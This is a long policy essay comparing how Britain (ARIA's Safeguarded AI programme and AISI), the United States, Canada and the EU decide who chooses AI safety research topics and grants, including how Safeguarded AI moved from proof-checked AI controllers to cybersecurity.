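Amanda Solloway, then science minister, refused to give the Advanced Research and Invention Agency a fixed subject. She said a limited remit would favour "short-term political priorities" over expert judgement, according to Research Professional News' *Advanced Research and Invention Agency will meet UK's 'obligation' to try different*.

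The clearest promises that ministers will not choose ARIA's subjects are in two documents outside the Act. Under DSIT and ARIA's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA decides its portfolio of programmes, and people with relevant technical expertise allocate money to projects. The four governments of the United Kingdom made a similar promise in the UK government's *Agreement on the Independence of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*. But the first document confers no legal powers or duties, and no court can enforce the second. The Act sets no limit on the conditions a minister may attach to a grant. If a future minister offered ARIA £50 million on condition that it study one method of controlling AI, the minister would break both promises but might not break the law.

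The national security power matters more for AI than for most subjects. The business department's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (BEIS, 2022) give the example of a minister ordering ARIA to end a particular partnership. The Act allows a minister to intervene in a single project in this way whenever the minister considers it "necessary or expedient". Much AI safety research concerns cyber-attacks and other threats to the state, so a minister could often make that case.

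Short of that, ministers stay out of project choice, as the Haldane principle requires. They also give up the choice of broad fields and goals, which the principle would let them keep. The chief scientific advisers of the four governments meet twice a year to pass their priorities to ARIA, but the agency need not act on them. If a voter thinks ARIA is backing the wrong kind of AI safety research, the responsible minister can truthfully reply that someone else chose it. That person is usually a programme director, who also chose the projects.

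### An AI with a gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, directed ARIA's AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that developers relied too heavily on testing. A tester can put thousands of questions to a model and find nothing wrong, but users will ask questions that nobody tested. He wanted a guarantee that covered every situation within a defined range, as engineers expect for a bridge or an aircraft.

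His method has three parts. Suppose an AI system is to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. First, experts and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including its power stations, its customers and the ways in which equipment fails. Next, they write a safety specification, which is a precise statement of what must not happen. One of Dalrymple's examples can be put like this:

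P(the AI harms someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Finally, another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets this limit in the modelled world. Finding one may be extremely hard, but a small, simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper", because no AI system would go into use without passing the check.

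The check can also run while the system is working. Before each action, the software checks that a simple backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the world. If the modellers forget that repair crews sometimes work on the power lines, a worker could die even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple planned for people to audit every model and for software to warn when real data stopped matching it. He chose applications that scientists already understand well, such as power grids, and avoided those where a tiny change at the start alters everything later. That is sensible for a demonstration, but it leaves out much of what people want AI for, such as legal advice, where nobody has a mathematical model of everything that could go wrong.

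### Who received the money

ARIA's main web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project. Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute a common objection to his idea.

| Area | Objection to refute | Plan in 2024 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can define safety formally in the real world | A language for models and specifications, and software to check proofs | Expanded, with £18m from machine learning |
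| Machine learning | AI that meets such a definition would be too costly or too weak | Training AI to write models, find proofs and act within the limits | Cancelled |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | Two to four full teams, in fields such as energy or supply chains | Redirected to cybersecurity |

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 teams working on the theory behind the tools. Most consist of mathematicians and computer scientists at universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and York. ARIA also funded groups in Pisa and Tallinn, and two independent researchers. It now marks several theory projects as closed, which may mean only that the grants ended as planned.

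For the applications, ARIA first paid teams to find out what users needed. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

A conventional panel would probably have struggled with these projects, which make sense as parts of one plan. A specialist in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that several of the teams use, has no reason to rate interviews about drug deliveries highly, and a supply-chain expert could say little about category theory. Dalrymple also acknowledged that people commonly thought guarantees of this kind "either impossible or impracticable". Reviewers who held that view would have marked down every proposal in the programme.

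### How the programme changed

ARIA planned to fund the machine-learning area through one grant of £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single organisation. It wanted a non-profit with strict security, because Dalrymple expected the work to make accidents rarer but also make misuse of AI easier. ARIA paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, and set a deadline of 1 October in its call for applications (ARIA, 2025).

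ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to pay for, so he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He had not realised he could abandon the competition so close to its deadline. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive both agreed.

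In 2026 ARIA also dropped the next round of applications. It had hoped to show that companies could sell AI inside a gatekeeper instead of offering the public a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA had hypothesised that companies might hold back models with dangerous uses, but it wrote that companies' open release of powerful models had falsified this. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser to it.

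In May 2026 Ammann gave a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the thesis. Dalrymple had hoped that rival countries and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees. He calculated that they might agree if the method would make it safe to release such AI within 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. Ammann now thought a timely agreement less likely. She turned the programme towards making society harder to attack, beginning with software that AI writes and proves secure.

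According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the current competition has teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break each system. Applications are open on a rolling basis, and the programme ends in December 2027.

This is a large change of purpose, from keeping powerful AI systems within safe limits in 2024 to mainly using AI, with the same mathematics, to protect other things in 2026. The programme also relies on work that it does not fund. Ammann wrote that how much AI agents can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". A government that had counted the £59 million as spending on AI control would now have to count much of it as cybersecurity, although no minister had decided on the change.

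### One person's bet

Stopping the £18 million competition was probably right, because there is little point in funding something that companies are about to produce anyway. A funder that had to follow its published procedure to the end might have awarded the grant regardless. IFP, a US think tank that campaigns for faster science funding, has similarly argued that one American agency responded to COVID-19 faster than another partly because its officials could award grants themselves.

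This flexibility hurt the applicants. Some had worked on their proposals for months, and good teams may hesitate to apply to ARIA again. The case is also weaker evidence for relying on a lone director than it seems, because Dalrymple had the information but a colleague had the idea of stopping.

Suppose a director in the invented example of four research areas, worth 1, 2, 3 and 10, funds only one. She finds the best area with probability *p* and always picks the best projects in whichever area she chooses, which adds 1 to the value. Her expected result is 11*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 8*p*. A funder that divides its money equally among all four areas and picks the best projects in each gets 5. The director therefore does better on average if *p* exceeds a quarter, the probability of finding the best area by guessing. But if *p* is 0.4, she still has a 60 per cent chance of a result of 4 or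 less. An agency can accept that risk if it employs many directors who disagree. ARIA has directors in many subjects, but a programme in another subject does not protect against a mistaken theory of AI safety.

The assumptions that failed in Safeguarded AI were about how fast companies would progress, what they would release and whether governments would cooperate, not about the mathematics. A panel of mathematicians would have been no better placed than Dalrymple to notice that they were wrong, though a panel that included people from AI companies and diplomacy might have been. Dalrymple asked for outside comment on his thesis and moved the applications work forward because of it. Outside comment is a useful check, but he was free to ignore it.

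Outsiders have few formal ways to question such choices. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people demand documents from public bodies. The government argued that a small agency should not have to process the requests. Parallel Parliament (2021) records a Lords debate in which Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, supported an amendment to remove the exemption, arguing that any new public body should be open to such requests, but the government kept it. In an agreement with DSIT, ARIA committed to publishing who receives its programme money, except where national security prevents it, and Parliament's auditor can examine whether ARIA gives value for money. ARIA has also chosen to explain its changes to Safeguarded AI, quite candidly, but none of this would oblige it to release the assessments behind a decision to drop a technical area.

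### When has a programme failed?

Parliament expected ARIA to fail often, so a failed programme is poor evidence that ARIA chose badly. The Act allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring great benefits but carries a high risk of failure, and according to the explanatory notes, only a small fraction of its goals are expected to succeed.

Even ARIA's full record may not show whether programme directors do better than review panels. When the agency began, Wonkhe doubted that its initial £800 million was enough to test a funder of this kind. That sum would pay for 13 programmes at £59 million each. If each had a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough, there would be about a one-in-four chance (0.9^13) that none succeeded, and Parliament could then close the agency even though it had worked as intended.

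The changes to Safeguarded AI make it even harder to judge. Dalrymple's original test was fairly demanding, since it required an AI system with guarantees to outperform existing methods in at least one field, in a use worth billions of pounds. ARIA has cancelled the work that was meant to produce this system, so nobody will find out whether he was right that it could compete. Ammann wants credible demonstrations by 2027, but expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme has ended. ARIA's first formal review is due in 2032, and by then it may be impossible to tell whether the original programme had failed or was a good one that the new direction rescued.

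### Evidence from America

Most research on DARPA consists of case studies, and people remember successes such as the internet better than programmes that led nowhere. The best statistical evidence comes from ARPA-E, an American agency that applies DARPA's methods to energy. Its directors obtain outside reviews of every full proposal but may disregard them. This allowed Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, to compare the proposals the directors funded with those the reviewers' scores would have selected.

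In a study of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, programme directors selected 31 per cent. Each extra point on reviewers' five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, but directors often overruled the scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55 per cent would not have been funded if the agency had simply chosen the proposals with the highest average scores. Directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another gave a low score. They also seemed to prefer proposals that reviewers called "creative".

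The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others in publications, patents and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. So the directors took on more disputed ideas without visibly worse results, which is encouraging. But this does not show that they chose better than the reviewers would have, because Goldstein and Kearney could not follow the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down. The results would also look much the same if scores predicted little about which good proposals would succeed, as the NIH studies suggest, and the directors had picked almost at random. The measures cover only a few years, whereas it may take decades to learn whether a new energy technology succeeds. Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies that have ARPA-E funding, as the paper discloses.

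Officials may not make bold choices just because they have the legal authority to. At the US National Science Foundation, officials could award some exploratory grants without outside review. They spent only a fifth as much on these grants as some senior colleagues thought they should, according to a 2014 report quoted by the Good Science Project, which studies research funding. Many seemed uncomfortable deciding without reviewers. ARPA-E avoids this partly by hiring directors for three-year terms, so they have no long career at the agency to protect.

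The evidence applies to some kinds of AI safety problem more than others. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that the programme-director model suits research with a definite mission on early-stage technologies, where existing companies and funders are neglecting good ideas. Safeguarded AI met those conditions well in 2024, when few people were working on guarantees. By late 2025 its machine-learning part no longer met them, because companies were developing the same abilities.

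Energy research also has a great advantage over alignment because people can measure its success. One ARPA-E programme asked for car batteries at $250 per kilowatt-hour when they typically cost $800 to $1,200. Anyone could check the price, whatever the programme's director believed about chemistry. The defence department can try out what DARPA funds. Alignment has neither an agreed measure of success nor an obvious customer, so a director with a mistaken theory could fund projects based on it for years, and they might all look successful by the theory's own standards.

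Secure software is much closer to the battery because it can be tested directly. In an earlier DARPA programme, specialists attacked formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter, and the software withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. She knows the subject better than most reviewers, though she also has more reason than most to believe in it. Since Safeguarded AI moved into cybersecurity, it can be tested by whether attackers break the software, which does not depend on its director's opinion.

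## How do the United States, Canada and the European Union divide the decision?

At the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research in computing, officials decide which proposals to fund after hearing from reviewers. A programme officer asks outside experts without conflicts of interest to comment on each proposal, then recommends a decision to the head of the division, who generally has the final say, as Zhang explains in *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (2025). The programme officer and the division head are both career civil servants who stay in post when the president changes.

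American reviewers therefore never had the final say that Willetts gave researchers in Britain. Politicians stayed out of choosing projects largely by custom. Carrie Wolinetz, a former senior adviser at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Zhang that political appointees used to be "very careful not to interfere" in review and funding decisions.

### A safety programme that a charity helped to pay for

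Congress sets the NSF's total budget every year. Donald Trump asked for a 55 per cent cut for 2026, but negotiators from both houses agreed to take only 3.4 per cent off a budget of $9.06 billion and to hold research spending at $7.18 billion (Mervis, 2026, *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts*). The research money covers every science, so the amount for AI safety depends mostly on which programmes the NSF opens.

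In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a call for proposals in partnership with Open Philanthropy, the charity now called Coefficient Giving, and the related Good Ventures Foundation. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), invited research on making AI systems robust to extreme events and on monitoring them for unsafe behaviour. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million for the programme and described its aim as finding ways to guarantee that machine learning systems are safe.

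ExecutiveGov reported that eleven projects shared the first $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. If all of the charity's money went into that round, the charity paid for nearly half of it. The funded projects included work on reinforcement learning methods that take account of safety. Such work suits robots and vehicles better than chatbots, because a safe state is harder to define for a chatbot.

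The partners made a strategic decision by agreeing on the topic, and the charity's $5 million made it cheaper for the NSF to agree. The topic was still broad enough to leave the NSF's reviewers and officials a real choice of projects. The programme's second and final deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has archived the call, but some of the research continues. The grant-listing website GrantEngine gives an end date of July 2027 for a project that tests safety methods on small self-driving race cars.

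A successor this specific now looks less likely. The NSF plans to issue fewer, broader calls for proposals, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. The agency also reported trouble finding reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies, and AI safety fits both descriptions. To address the problem, the NSF will first revise its rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest.

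In December 2025 the NSF also cut the minimum number of reviewers for most proposals from three outsiders to two people, one of whom may sometimes be an NSF employee (McKenzie 2026, *FYI science policy briefs*). If American reviewers agree as little as those at the two British research councils, going from three reviewers to two lowers the reliability of their average score from 0.49 to 0.39. Programme officers then have to rely more on their own judgement.

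Even a full set of reviewers may struggle to judge the part of an application that matters most for safety. The NSF judges proposals on intellectual merit and on "broader impacts", meaning their benefit to society. A clever proof about neural networks scores well on intellectual merit, but whether it would make a dangerous system safer falls mainly under broader impacts. In a survey for the National Science Board's *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), 96 per cent of respondents found the intellectual merit criterion clear, but only 53 per cent said the same of broader impacts.

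### The priorities in the AI Action Plan

The White House set its own priorities for AI safety research in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use AI in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme, led by DARPA with the NSF and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, on three subjects:

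- interpretability
- AI control
- adversarial robustness, which is a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail

It also proposed giving these subjects priority in the next national strategy for AI research and holding events where academics would search AI systems for weaknesses.

All three are recognised parts of alignment research or close to it, and two are among the 11 areas of the Alignment Project's agenda. The administration wanted fewer restrictions on AI companies, but it chose much the same topics as AISI's specialists. In the plan, it also told the government's standards institute to remove misinformation and diversity from its framework for managing AI risks, much as Peter Kyle had taken bias out of AISI's remit five months earlier.

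By 2026 DARPA and the NSF were planning a joint programme called AI Forge on the same three subjects. According to Granted, a company that sells help with grant applications, the plan listed 15 priority challenges within those subjects and projects worth $750,000 to $3 million. The agencies asked researchers for comments by 22 June, before fixing the terms. The president's advisers had chosen the three subjects and specialists at the agencies turned them into 15 challenges, roughly as ministers and research councils are supposed to share the work in Britain.

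### The order of August 2025

Two weeks after the Action Plan, Trump signed an executive order that changed who approves federal grants. *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025) gives "senior appointees", most of whom the president can dismiss at will, a role in every grant competition.

| Step | The NSF's earlier practice | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | Staff write and issue it | A senior appointee, or someone the appointee designates, must approve it |
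| Expert review | At least three outside reviewers for most grants | At least one expert, who may be the programme officer |
| Award | A career official generally decides | An appointee or designee reviews each award before the agency makes it, using "independent judgment" |
| After the award | Staff monitor progress | An appointee reviews it every year, and the agency may end it if priorities change |

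Agencies may still use peer review, but appointees must treat the results as advice and not "routinely" defer to them. Awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

The American order would nearly satisfy section 103 of Britain's 2017 Act, which calls for an evaluation of each proposal but does not specify who then decides. A government might use that gap as the American order does.

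Supporters of the order have a reasonable point about accountability. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Zhang that agencies had always dropped grants that were badly out of line with their priorities, and that the order made this practice public. He also called review committees "notoriously conservative", which fits the evidence that they penalise risky projects. But his remedy, giving more power to officials with a record of spotting good research, is an argument for programme officers, whom the order places under appointees. Banks also said it would be a travesty if research priorities became purely political tools.

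Wolinetz doubted that appointees could do the reviews properly. NIH alone receives 60,000 applications a year. Even if appointees looked only at the successful ones, about a fifth of the total, they would have about 50 to consider every working day. She expected either long delays or a cursory check. A cursory check can still do harm, because an official with no time to read a proposal can search it for particular words. Jesus Soriano, a programme officer who leads the NSF employees' union, said that staff already had to flag proposals containing words such as "woman" or "climate".

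The effect on AI safety research would be uneven. Applicants proposing interpretability research can cite the Action Plan as evidence that their work advances the president's priorities. Applicants studying whether a recruitment system discriminates by race would have much more trouble, although both projects are safety research. The order also contains a complaint that the NSF spent millions on "AI-powered social media censorship tools", so researchers studying how to detect AI-generated falsehoods would have reason to worry too. Researchers can describe their work differently in response, but this makes their applications less informative to reviewers.

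### What is in force in late 2026

The order has been in force since August 2025, but it cannot override existing law and needed new regulations to take full effect. On 29 May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and 41 agencies proposed those regulations. They would repeat the order's main terms and also restrict collaboration with foreign researchers, according to *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. This restriction would hurt alignment research in particular, because the field's few specialists are spread over several countries.

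OMB may lack the authority to make the proposed changes. It relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets one of its officials set "financial management policies and requirements" for the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) points out that this law does not expressly allow OMB to bind universities and other outsiders. Under the proposal, OMB's later changes would also apply to grant recipients without each agency making its own rule, so a future White House could alter the terms of every research grant in one step.

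The proposal drew almost half a million responses and threats of legal action (Roll Call, *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*, 2026). Congress then passed a temporary funding bill that bars OMB from issuing the rule, or a substantially similar one, before 11 December 2026. The House passed the bill by 370 votes to 48, though Republicans there had rejected two earlier attempts to block the proposal (Zhang, *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September.

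The NSF had meanwhile drafted changes to match OMB's. Knott (2026) reported in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* that the agency received more than 3,200 comments and set those changes aside until OMB finishes its rule. In an appeal titled *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), AIBS, a biologists' organisation, says other agencies are still adopting parts of the proposal. It wants Congress to renew the ban and extend it to those agencies.

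The ban applies to the rule but not the order, and officials ended grants without waiting for the rule or the order. By August 2025 the NSF and NIH had terminated thousands of grants, saying that these no longer matched the agencies' priorities. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, initiated many of the NSF terminations, and that the White House marked other NSF grants to be cut.

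The legal basis for these terminations is older than the Trump order. Until 2020, federal guidance let an agency end a grant on its own initiative only if the recipient broke its terms. OMB then let agencies end grants that no longer served their priorities, and the NSF has included this power in its standard conditions since at least November 2020. Few people objected at the time. A federal judge in Massachusetts has since said that the administration could not change the terms of existing grants to justify cancelling them, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*.

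Other protections have proved weak. In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 members of the NSF's independent board, one of them told CBS News (*Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*, 2026). In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) connects the dismissals with Congress's decision in 2012 to stop requiring the Senate to confirm board members, which the research community accepted without understanding what it was giving up. In his account, the NSF's most reliable defenders were the congressional committees that control its funding.

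### Canada pays a charity to choose

Canada gives ministers less say over individual projects, at least on paper. When the federal government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, it divided the institute's research into two streams. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs projects that departments ask for, an arrangement similar to Lord Rothschild's model. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs a stream that its president called "applied and investigator-led" (CIFAR), which is closer to the model of Haldane's committee.

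CIFAR is an independent charity that has long managed Canada's national programme for recruiting AI researchers. The government gives it C$27 million for the safety programme, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). So ministers set the amount and the general subject.

CIFAR sets the programme's priorities. Its co-directors told Lowey that the programme would begin with current and emerging risks, and would leave aside the possibility that an AI much more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. This strategic decision has a large effect on alignment research, and a minister could easily have made it. Canadians who think it mistaken have to complain to CIFAR, which is a charity. CIFAR itself describes the programme more broadly, though, and promises to address "both short- and long-term risks" of the most advanced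 systems (CIFAR).

CIFAR then runs the competitions and makes the awards. It has used three formats:

| Scheme | Awards | What the topic covers |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants, June 2025 | 10 projects, $100,000 each for a year | AI safety in general |
| Solution Networks, 2025 | 2 networks, $700,000 each | Bias against dialects; AI-generated evidence in court |
| Catalyst Projects, March 2026 | 8 projects, over $1 million in total | Social, ethical and governance questions |

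The grants are small. Each of the first ten could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The programme awarded $2.4 million in its first year (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), and the second round of Catalyst awards brought the total to about an eighth of the $27 million.

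The first winning projects vary widely within a broad topic. Yoshua Bengio leads one on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Others aim to detect foreign interference, stop models from memorising private information, and align AI with human values, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Bengio's project and the one on values are alignment research by most definitions, so the co-directors' decision to set aside existential risk evidently did not exclude work that bears on it.

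CIFAR itself narrowed the field for the second round. *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), its call for proposals, invited only applications led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. The call describes CIFAR as leading the research "independently", and nothing in it suggests that ministers asked for the restriction. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) reports eight winners. A mathematician studying deceptive AI systems could not have led an application in that round, but could have sought funding elsewhere, for example from the Alignment Project, which both CIFAR and the Canadian institute support.

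Ministers who dislike CIFAR's choices cannot simply overrule an award, because the government has already given CIFAR the money. But they can decline to renew the funding or attach tighter conditions next time. CIFAR depends on the federal government for much more than this programme, so it has an incentive to avoid choices that would embarrass its main funder. An independent body is best protected from political pressure when it has several large funders or a budget that runs beyond the next election.

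### Two systems inside the European Union

The European Union uses both approaches that British ministers and researchers argue over. Horizon Europe, its research fund for 2021 to 2027, includes the European Research Council (ERC), where scientists choose their own subjects, and a much larger set of calls for proposals on subjects that governments have agreed. British researchers have been able to compete for both since 2024.

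National governments and the European Parliament set the budget of the European Research Council (ERC), about €2 billion a year. Politicians have little say after that. A Scientific Council of researchers decides how to run the competitions and chooses the experts for the panels, which judge proposals on scientific excellence alone. Its members regard these powers as the core of their independence, which the ERC (2024) defined as the ability to determine how its calls work and how researchers manage their grants.

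The European Research Council (ERC) has no AI safety programme and sets aside no money for the subject. It funds safety research when a proposal wins a grant on its merits. Since 2019, for example, it has funded Marta Kwiatkowska's work at Oxford on proving that neural networks behave reliably, including when someone has slightly altered an image to cause an error. Officials did not choose this subject and could not make the ERC fund more work on it.

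Researchers are free to propose unusual approaches to alignment to the ERC, but their chance of funding is slim. Success rates in some ERC calls have dropped as low as 5 per cent, according to Science|Business. At that rate, panels must reject most of the excellent proposals, and studies of peer review find that scores are least informative when choosing among proposals of that quality.

In Horizon Europe, officials choose the topics before researchers apply. The European Commission drafts work programmes, each covering a couple of years and many separate topics, and a committee of officials from the member states votes on the drafts. Once the Commission publishes a topic, groups of universities and companies from several countries submit proposals. Independent experts score the proposals on excellence, impact and the quality of the plan, and the Commission funds them from the top of the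 ranking until the money runs out.

The topics can be narrow. One from 2021 covered "verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency" in AI, to help European industry compete. This phrasing is typical of a text that many governments have negotiated, and it meant that an applicant interested only in robustness also had to say something about energy use and industrial competitiveness. Another topic in the same work programme funded the expansion of Europe's networks of AI research centres. Its winners included ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, which studies robustness, privacy and human control of AI. A German cybersecurity institute coordinates ELSA.

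Member states' approval gives these priorities a democratic basis that AISI's and CIFAR's agendas lack. It also slows funding, because the Commission must consult, draft and win the vote before a call opens. Applicants then need months to form a consortium.

### The EU budget from 2028

Science|Business reported that the Commission has proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034. The ERC would get €31.5 billion, or 18 per cent, which is nearly double its present budget. That comes to €4.5 billion a year, but the Scientific Council says the ERC needs €5 billion to reach its potential. Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, called the increase insufficient. The ERC would also have new commitments, such as seven-year grants of €7 million each.

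Researchers have objected more strongly to changes in how the ERC is governed. The Commission wants to shorten the ERC president's term and align the ERC more closely with the Commission's corporate policies. The economist Daniel Gros, in Science|Business' *Experts defend ERC from Commission overreach in FP10*, called the shorter term the dangerous part of the plan and saw no reason for it in an organisation that funds long-term research. A president who needs reappointment sooner has more reason to listen to the people who arrange it, although the changes would not let a commissioner pick grants.

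The Commission already has some influence over who runs the ERC. Experts will propose new members of the Scientific Council, but the Commission recently chose the six-person committee of senior scientists and research administrators that will do this, according to The Brussels Times' *New team tasked to reshape EU's top research body for bold future*.

The EU's member states have defended scientists against the Commission, perhaps because each gains little from steering the ERC and would lose if another country steered it. Minutes of an October 2025 meeting record that governments had already disagreed with the plan to bring the ERC under corporate policies (ERC, 2025). In comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland backed amendments to preserve the ERC's independence and insisted that excellence "must remain the sole criterion" for its grants.

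Negotiators are handling the long-term budget separately from the programme's legal texts (ERC, 2026). Parliament has only a consultative role on one of those texts. Repasi (2026) prepared its opinion in *Draft report on the proposal for a Council decision*, but the member states decide. The ERC could therefore win its independence but lose part of its budget increase, or get the full increase without the independence.

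### How narrow is the topic when experts take over?

The four systems differ most clearly in how far politicians, or officials acting for them, narrow the subject before experts take over. The table lists the systems from the broadest subject to the narrowest.

| System | Narrowest subject that politicians or their representatives choose | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| EU: European Research Council | None | Applicants choose the subject and panels choose the projects |
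| Britain: UKRI's AI programme | AI | UKRI and the research councils |
| Canada: CIFAR | AI safety | CIFAR, which writes narrower calls and makes the awards |
| Britain: AISI | AI security, with named concerns such as criminal misuse | AISI, which writes the agenda and selects the projects |
| United States: Action Plan | Interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA and the NSF |
| EU: Horizon Europe calls | A single topic, such as verifiable robustness | Independent experts, who rank the proposals |
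| United States: the 2025 order | A single proposal | Nobody, since an appointee reviews the award |

Horizon Europe is next to the American order in the table, but its applicants are far better protected, because national officials agree on a topic before they have seen any proposals and the experts' ranking then settles who gets the money. Officials can favour a subject, and a well-connected consortium may lobby for wording that suits it, but officials cannot replace the winner with an applicant they prefer. An American appointee reviews an award knowing who has applied, what they have found before and whether their university has been in dispute with the White House.

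Ministers in Canada and Britain set a broad topic, AI safety or security, and leave specialists the difficult choice of whether that means dialect bias, debate between AI systems or something that neither country has funded. Those specialists probably know more than the officials who vote on Horizon Europe's topics. But a researcher who thinks Horizon Europe is about to neglect an important danger can at least raise it with her own government, which votes on the work programme before the call opens.

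## Which arrangements could keep the two decisions apart?

Horizon Europe sets its topics before anyone applies, and different people then rank the proposals. At AISI, the scientists who wrote the alignment agenda also rejected most of the applicants. A funder could separate the two decisions in at least six ways. Other fields have tried most of them, though rarely with grants as large as those in alignment research.

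### State the problem and leave the methods open

A minister who wants alignment research could publish a problem without favouring any approach to it. The problem might be how to check an AI system's work when no person can judge the result. Applicants could then propose debate between two systems, a mathematical proof or a method from economics.

The best evidence for this approach comes from the US Air Force, which ran two kinds of research competition for companies at the same time. Officials specified the product they wanted in conventional competitions, while companies proposed their own ideas in open ones. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that open awards led to more commercial innovation and more military use of the technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they tied companies more closely to the programme.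 Open competitions may attract different companies, but Howell and colleagues found evidence that openness has a separate benefit.

The Air Force could see whether its own units adopted a product. Alignment research has no such customer, so a funder would find it harder to learn whether an open call had worked.

Openness may also save money. The NIH and most other funders had long assumed that scientists would change direction in response to targeted calls, according to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated from NIH data that it takes a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change topic even slightly. More productive scientists tend to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the cost. Still, a cryptographer who can use cryptography on a stated problem has to change their research less than one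 who must first learn the funder's preferred method.

Defining a funding call around an open problem prevents a minister from favouring one team by naming a technique that only it uses. But it doesn't settle which theory of alignment to back. If the minister doesn't decide that, the review panel will, while appearing only to choose projects.

### Reserve money for ideas outside the agenda

A funder can guard against a mistaken agenda by reserving a fixed share of its budget for research that does not have to follow that agenda. Lord Rothschild suggested about a tenth for contractors' own research, and UKRI's separate budgets for different purposes do something similar for science as a whole. Applicants to the reserved share of an alignment fund would have to explain how their work bears on safety, but the work would not have to fit a list of priorities.

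Since 2019, the Austrian Science Fund has run 1000 Ideas, a separate scheme for unconventional research. It offers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years and hides applicants' names from the reviewers. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) evaluated the scheme for the fund in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*. They found that winners' later work combined fields in newer ways than that of unsuccessful applicants, and that its citations varied more widely than those of researchers with ordinary grants.

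About a fifth of the winners said their original approach had failed. Vingre put the figure at around a quarter in a later article, *Funding high-risk research*. Either figure is reasonable for a scheme for risky ideas, and a failure rate near zero would have been more worrying.

It is less clear how much of this work needed the scheme. The evaluators concluded that most of the funded ideas would not have gone ahead without it. But only 37 per cent of the unsuccessful applicants they surveyed said they would drop the idea, while the rest would reapply or look for money elsewhere. Winners raised €47.5 million in further grants, nearly three times what the scheme had spent, though good researchers might have raised much of that anyway.

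Vingre and colleagues advised the fund to keep the scheme separate, because larger grants and stricter tests of feasibility would bring back cautious choices. The same argument applies to alignment. At the Alignment Project, a proposal that rejected AISI's view of the problem had to compete with proposals that accepted it. Reserving a share of the money for such proposals would remove that handicap, but only if different reviewers assessed them.

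### A board that publishes its disagreements

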